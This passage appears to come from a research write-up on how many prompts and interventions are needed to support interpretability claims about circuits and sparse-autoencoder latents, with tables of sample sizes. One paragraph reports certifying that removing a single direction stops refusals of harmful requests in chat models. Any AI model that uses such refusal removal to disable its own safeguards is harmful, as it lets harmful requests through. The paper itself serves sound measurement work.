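D = μ log(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/(1 − τ))

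The next table applies the formula to a threshold of 0.90 and an error rate of 5%.

| True success rate | Lower limit on the average number of trials |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 28 |
| 0.97 | 82 |
| 0.95 | 180 |
| 0.92 | 1,300 |
| 0.905 | 21,000 |

When the true success rate is near the threshold, halving the distance between them roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed. When He and colleagues tested claims about circuits in practice, they needed between 3.5 and 19 times the lower limit on the number of prompts. A pool of 100 prompts can therefore confirm a success rate above 0.90 only if the true rate is close to 1.

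They also tested the common practice of estimating a circuit's success rate on a batch of prompts and accepting the claim if the estimate passes the threshold. In six GPT-2 models, they set the threshold half a percentage point above the success rate of the best circuit of the claimed size, which made the claim false. This method still accepted the claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. At a success rate of 0.90, an estimate from 100 prompts has a standard error of 3 percentage points, six times the half-point gap. Comparing many circuits on the same prompts also makes it more likely that at least one passes by luck.

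The form of a claim also affects how many interventions are needed to test it. To show that some set of two attention heads is enough for a task, a researcher only has to find one set that works. To show that no smaller set is enough, the researcher must rule out every smaller set. He et al. certified 220 of 223 claims of the first kind in seven chat models, using between 32 and 45,000 interventions. For claims of the second kind, ruling out all single heads took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out all pairs took 100,000 to 300,000.

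One of their tests comes close to a typical use of SAE latents. In the five models that refused most harmful requests, they used 120 to 200 trials to certify that removing a single direction prevented refusals on more than 90% of such requests. They found these directions without an SAE, but a latent's decoder direction could be tested the same way.

### Requirements by claim

The same reasoning gives a rough minimum for other claims about features, though some of these are matters of judgement. To test a label's accuracy, 100 texts per condition seems reasonable, because 90 correct answers would put the true rate between 0.83 and 0.94. For recurrence, the sample size is the number of training runs, however many prompts each run uses. If a latent returned in 10 of 10 independent runs, the lower limit on its recurrence rate would be 0.72. Repeated splits of one pool give weaker evidence because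 they share prompts.

Completeness is the hardest claim to support, since one missing feature is enough to refute it.

In the table, "derived" means that the number follows from a formula and its assumptions, and "measured" means that it comes from an experiment.

| Claim | Unit of sampling | Smallest defensible design | What it cannot show | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An example exists | One prompt | One prompt on which others can repeat the result | How often it happens | Derived |
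| A latent predicts a label | Prompt, or template if prompts share one | For accuracy above 0.90: choose the latent on 20 prompts per group, then test it on 35 fresh prompts with no errors | Accuracy on other sources, or an effect on the model's output | 35 derived; 20 per group judgement |
| Changing a latent changes behaviour | Prompt on which the researcher makes the change | For a success rate above 0.90 with freedom to stop early: 64 successes and no failures | The effect of other kinds of change | Measured on an image classifier, not on latents |
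| A label is accurate | Text, from each source that the claim covers | For each source, 100 texts on which the latent fires, strongly or weakly, and 100 chosen by meaning | Whether another label would fit better | Judgement |
| A feature recurs | Training run | Ten splits of the pool into halves, with different seeds and a seed-only control; about 20 million unique activations per half for 16,384 latents | Whether the model itself uses the feature | Judgement; 20 million measured for reconstruction only |
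| A dictionary is complete | Feature on a list made without using the dictionary | None; testing every feature on the list supports a claim about that list | Whether features outside the list are missing | Judgement |
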